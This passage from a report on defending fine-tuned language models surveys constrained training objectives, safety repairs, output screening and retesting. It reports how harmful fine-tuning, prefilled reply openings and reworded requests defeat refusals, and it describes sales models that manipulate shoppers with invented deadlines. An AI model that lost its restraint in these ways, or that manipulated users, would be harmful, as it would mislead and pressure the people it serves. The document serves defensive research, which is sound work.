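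Well-adjusted versions of these methods would therefore probably give some protection to a careless developer whose data might contain a few bad examples, but they would only slightly delay one determined to remove the restraint. Both studies scored replies to harmful requests, so they don't show whether any of the defences would keep a sales model from inventing deadlines.

### Constraining the fine-tuning itself

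A company that runs the fine-tuning can change what the training rewards. Qi and colleagues designed a training objective that lets a model learn a customer's task but keeps its opening words close to those of the original. Let ρₜ be the probability that the model now gives to the t-th token of an example reply, divided by the probability the original model gave it. Their objective is to minimise:

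loss = Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log(1 + ρₜ^(−βₜ))

The constant βₜ sets how strongly training protects each position. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, each token's pull on the weights is multiplied by:

2 / (1 + ρₜ^βₜ)

At the start, ρₜ and this factor are both 1, so training proceeds as usual. Suppose a token has since become ten times as likely. With β = 2, which Qi and colleagues used for the second to fifth tokens, the factor is 2/101, or about 0.02, and training almost stops making the token more likely. With β = 0.1, which they used after the fifth token, the factor is about 0.89, so the model can go on learning the rest of the reply.

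Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 88.9 percent, but with the constraint the rate reached only 4.6 percent. The constraint also reduced unintended loss of restraint. Training the model to summarise conversations raised the rate to 23.4 percent without the constraint and 3.2 percent with it, and the summaries were nearly as good. The constraint limited learning more in school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 25.5 to 41.7 percent with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 37.4 percent with the constraint, about a quarter less improvement.

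On a hosted service, such a constraint would apply to determined customers as well as careless ones. But Qi and colleagues tested it only against attacks that already existed, and a customer who knew about the constraint might get around it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train without it.

Two later methods refine the idea. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes holding the model's confidence steady only on a small set of safety-related words, which leaves the model freer to learn everything else. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tests a defence for models that write code. In five models, harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The defence recovered 63 to 83 percent of what each model had lost.

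All three methods protect refusals, so they don't protect honesty in a sales pitch, where the model isn't refusing anything. To do that, a company would need to constrain whole replies, which would make it harder for the model to learn the customer's task.

### Adding safety data and repairing the model afterwards

The simplest precaution is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the fine-tuning data. In an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues (2024), cited by Latif and colleagues, such examples made Llama models safer but also led them to refuse many harmless requests. They may also fail to prevent manipulation, as they did with the simulated therapist that learned from users' approval. A company would probably do better with examples of the behaviour it wants in its own setting, such as the ones that taught Javo not to invent discounts.

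A developer can also repair a model after fine-tuning. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) change the weights to make harmful replies less likely while barely affecting the model's performance on the task it has just learned. They think this is possible because fine-tuning hardly changed which harmful replies a model predicted well or badly. The correlation between a model's errors before and after fine-tuning was at least 0.77 for harmful replies in all six models tested, and at most 0.55 for ordinary text. They conclude that safety behaviour survives fine-tuning in a weaker form. But the correlation may be high simply because the fine-tuning data contained nothing like the harmful replies.

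Chhabra and colleagues need no further training. They take the feature of internal activity that produces refusals in the original model and write it into the weights of the fine-tuned copy. If h is the activity at one point in the model and r is the refusal feature, the edited model produces:

h′ = h + β · r

The strength β grows with how closely h resembles the activity that harmful requests usually cause, so ordinary requests should be almost unaffected.

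Latif and colleagues repaired VibeThinker-3B, a small model trained to reason. In each round they made 30 slightly different copies, scored the copies' replies for safety and helpfulness, and moved the weights towards the copies that did best. A penalty kept the model close to where it started. They needed only 30 training prompts, half of them harmless.

| Fine-tuned model | Repair | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | Effect on usefulness |
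|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, everyday instructions | Weight adjustment | 25.5% | 3.0% | Error on its task rose from 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, everyday instructions | Weight adjustment | 24.7% | 1.5% | Error on its task rose from 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | Refusal feature | 28.8% | 11.6% | No change on two medical tests |
| Llama 2 7B, law | Refusal feature | 17.0% | 6.5% | Up 1 point on one legal test, down 2 on another |
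| Llama 2 7B, finance | Refusal feature | 8.5% | 7.1% | Up 3 points on a finance test |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | Refusal feature | 20.0% | 5.4% | No change on two medical tests |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | Refusal feature | 71.8% | 7.0% | Down 1 point on a finance test |
| VibeThinker-3B, reasoning | Scored copies | 15.4% | 9.9% | Mathematics fell from 93.0% to 92.5% |

The three teams used different harmful requests, so the table can't show which repair is best. Within each row, the improvement is usually large and the side effects small. The Gemma model for finance had the largest side effects, losing 5 points on a general reading test and refusing 1.3 percent more harmless requests. The repair brought VibeThinker's rate slightly below the 10.5 percent of the ordinary Qwen model its makers had built on, but this result is less certain because it comes from a single training run and the same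 Claude model judged both the training and the test.

Repaired refusals can still be shallow. When testers supplied the first few words of the reply, the repaired Llama 3.1 responded harmfully 63 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the unrepaired copy and 47 percent for the original. Chhabra and colleagues' repair also protected Llama 2 unevenly against prompts designed to defeat refusals. One such attack still succeeded 43 percent of the time on the legal model, down from 66 percent.

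None of the three teams measured manipulation, either by counting tactics or by testing effects on people. Success with refusals might not carry over to manipulation. Chhabra and colleagues' edit, for example, acts strongly only when a request resembles a harmful one, which a request to sell someone a phone does not. The repaired model might refuse to write a fraudulent email but still pressure a shopper by saying that the last phone in stock is about to go.

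All these repairs depend on the developer wanting the restraint back, so they help a careless developer whose tests show that it has gone, but they don't stop someone who removed it on purpose.

### Screening on hosted services

A host can inspect training data before fine-tuning a customer's model. This stops crude attempts to make the model harmful, but Hossain and colleagues cite several kinds of training data that do so without setting off a company's moderation. Harmless data can also weaken restraint by accident, and it has no harmful content to detect. The host should therefore also test the fine-tuned model before handing it over. OpenAI already did some of this when its fine-tuning service was running normally.

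Screening a model's output guards against both accidental and deliberate damage to its restraint. O'Brien and colleagues note that classifiers that inspect users' requests greatly reduce successful attacks but are unlikely to stop them all. Manipulation is harder to screen for than instructions for a weapon, because a false deadline looks just like a true one. A shop's filter can check a stated price or discount against the shop's records, as Javo's did, but those records can't help it detect a guilt trip.

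False alarms are a further problem when manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of a sales assistant's 10,000 replies are manipulative, and a filter catches 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It will flag 90 manipulative replies and 495 honest ones, so only about 15 percent of its alarms will be correct. A company that blocked every flagged reply would interrupt many honest conversations and be tempted to make the filter less sensitive.

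A host can look for patterns across many conversations as well as judge single replies. A determined customer may get one altered model past the checks, but will find it harder to run a large campaign unnoticed.

### Retesting every derivative

Harmless fine-tuning has such unpredictable effects that a developer has to test a derivative to know whether it is still restrained. The test has to match how people will use the model, because the conditions can greatly change the result. Latif and colleagues found that switching on step-by-step reasoning, with no change to the weights, raised Qwen3 1.7B's rate of unsafe answers from 31.7 to 40.8 percent. They also found that rewording harmful requests in the most effective of twenty styles raised another small Qwen model's compliance from 13.1 to 91.5 percent.

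They also found that safety tests can give misleading results. In one set of harmful requests, VibeThinker gave no final answer 36 percent of the time, and counting these as refusals would have made it look safer than it was. Two evaluations compared the same pair of models with the same recorded settings. One model scored 3 points less safe than the other in the first evaluation and 5.5 points safer in the second. For their main results, the researchers therefore collected eight replies to each request.

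A good retest of persuasion would compare the derivative with its original in three ways. First, the developer would count each model's attempts to persuade on harmful topics, with and without an instruction to do so, since a model can pass a refusal test and still argue for conspiracy theories unprompted. Second, the developer would count manipulative tactics in realistic conversations, including ones with users who are sad, mistaken or trying to end the conversation. Third, the developer would measure effects on people by randomly assigning volunteers to the original, the derivative or a control group and having them discuss a harmless topic.

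The first two comparisons need only transcripts and could run after every change to a model. The third is slower, but a rough check is affordable. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of s points, the number of people needed for each model to detect a difference of d points is about:

n ≈ 16 · (s/d)²

With s = 20, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 250 people per model, compared with 1,600 for a difference of 2 points. A small company could run the larger study only when the transcripts had changed noticeably or the product was about to reach many more people. It should still run some human tests when the transcripts look the same, because a model can become more persuasive without using more of the tactics that anyone has listed.
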